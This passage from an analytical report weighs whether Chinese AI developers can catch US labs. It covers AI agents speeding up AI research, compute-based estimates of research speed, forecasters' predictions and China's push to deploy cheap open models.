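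*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for the systems that serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, which is well above a junior researcher's pay at OpenAI and more than most Chinese start-ups could afford.

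虎嗅网 reports that at Anthropic, the share of model development tasks led by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. At OpenAI, agents worked the equivalent of half a working day per researcher each day in May and 5.7 working days in October. Yet OpenAI's active experimenters were each running only 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025. Agents may also improve the choice of experiments, but the contrast suggests that something other than labour, probably compute, limits how many experiments researchers can run.

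#### Why the gap could widen at a constant compute ratio

The rough formula in the previous section made research speed proportional to √(researchers × compute). With equal numbers of researchers, a company with ten times the compute works about 3.2 times as fast. If agents do the research instead, the number of "researchers" also depends on compute, so

research speed ∝ √(compute × compute) = compute.

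The same tenfold compute advantage now makes research ten times as fast. A 3.5-fold advantage makes it 3.5 times as fast, up from 1.9. If the leader's agents also get twice as much done per chip, both speedups are multiplied by √2, or about 1.4.

The calculation assumes that agents replace people entirely and that both companies devote the same share of their chips to agents. Neither is true yet. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

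#### Has progress already sped up because of AI?

The most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second.

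Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break doesn't appear in two other measures, the ECI and METR's own capability index. METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they turn additional written reasoning into better answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

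Even if the acceleration is real, AI agents may not be the cause. gw's explanation for the break in loss is a backlog of pretraining research applied all at once, which does not require agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that the pace of improvement in ECI scores roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. If agents were driving progress, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. The pattern looks more like the two companies adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

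This matters for China because companies can copy a one-off improvement in training, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, but it is much harder to catch a rival whose current advantage helps it develop the next one.

METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside, but the public learned little about the cause. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

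#### Why the gap might not widen

If experiments are the bottleneck, adding more agents brings diminishing returns. American companies have had a large advantage in research compute since 2023, but the capability gap has not grown every year, because methods spread. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks that much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Chinese developers can eventually learn efficient methods, although secrecy of the kind Anthropic showed would delay them.

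Chinese companies can also use agents, but there is little evidence of how much they do. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software, which suggests that Chinese developers want the same help and sometimes get it from American models. They also have capable models of their own, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led all others on a test of command-line work in October. But according to Gradient Flow's newsletter article *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them*, the American lead in coding agents is large and shows no sign of closing. Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese users would matter more if its models became essential research tools.

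According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly because of AI. If it does, the next two years could matter more than the growth rates in the table above, since China's chip output will still be far behind then.

### What forecasters expect

Few people have given dates or odds, and those who have define catching up differently. At the January 2026 summit in Beijing, Justin Lin put the odds of a Chinese company moving ahead at under 20 per cent. According to The Decoder, Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought at the same summit that China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle. Both could be right, because a company can catch up without moving ahead.

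Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the strongest prediction. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", then softened this to say that China was just behind. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it benefits from the argument that the export controls have failed.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang | China will win, later softened |
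| January 2026 | Justin Lin | Less than a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years |
| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu | China could catch up in three to five years |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | The gap is unlikely to narrow much for two to three years; more uncertain after that |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 if one index's trends continue, and never if another's do |

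Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios without estimating the probability of either. It argues that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to secure their lead, a view that fits Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting its Chinese rivals.

Epoch's forecast has the clearest reasoning because it rests on chip supply, which changes slowly. All the forecasts in the table predate the November 2026 rule on remote access and the American advances of that autumn, both of which make an early Chinese lead less likely. But the odds Lin gave were not negligible, and nothing since then rules out a discovery that would put China ahead.

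### Leading in use without the best model

China could gain the most from AI without having the best model. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about building artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental work. Beijing's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, education and research, according to Brookings. Chinese companies are also putting AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and robots, where they can draw on the country's manufacturing strength.

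The USCC describes two reinforcing loops. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and the improved models attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In the physical loop, factories and robots that use AI generate data for improving it. Chip controls do little to stop this loop, because a factory can run a small model on modest hardware.

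Chinese open models have spread in the United States as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found them "already widely used across the American economy", though often hard to track, and said that no American open model matched them on price and performance. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips help them spread, because cloud companies offer Chinese models on the same servers as American ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper open models.

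Wide use does not automatically bring money or better models. When a company downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may earn nothing and see no data on how it is used. Gradient Flow argues that American developers have the stronger feedback loop, because customers doing serious work through their services reveal where the models fail. Factory data should help Chinese robots more than it helps a general-purpose model write software or do mathematics.

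China's price advantage has also become less reliable. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index at a quarter of the price per token, according to the USCC. By December, according to 虎嗅网, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 15 points higher. Low prices alone may no longer win customers, though open models still appeal to companies that want to modify a model or keep their data private.

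The value of leading in AI adoption depends on what the best models can do that slightly older ones can't. A hospital sorting records or a factory checking parts may gain little from a model eight months newer. In AI research, hacking or drug discovery, a small lead could be worth far more. If AI mostly improves ordinary work, China could benefit more than the United States even if it stays second at the frontier.
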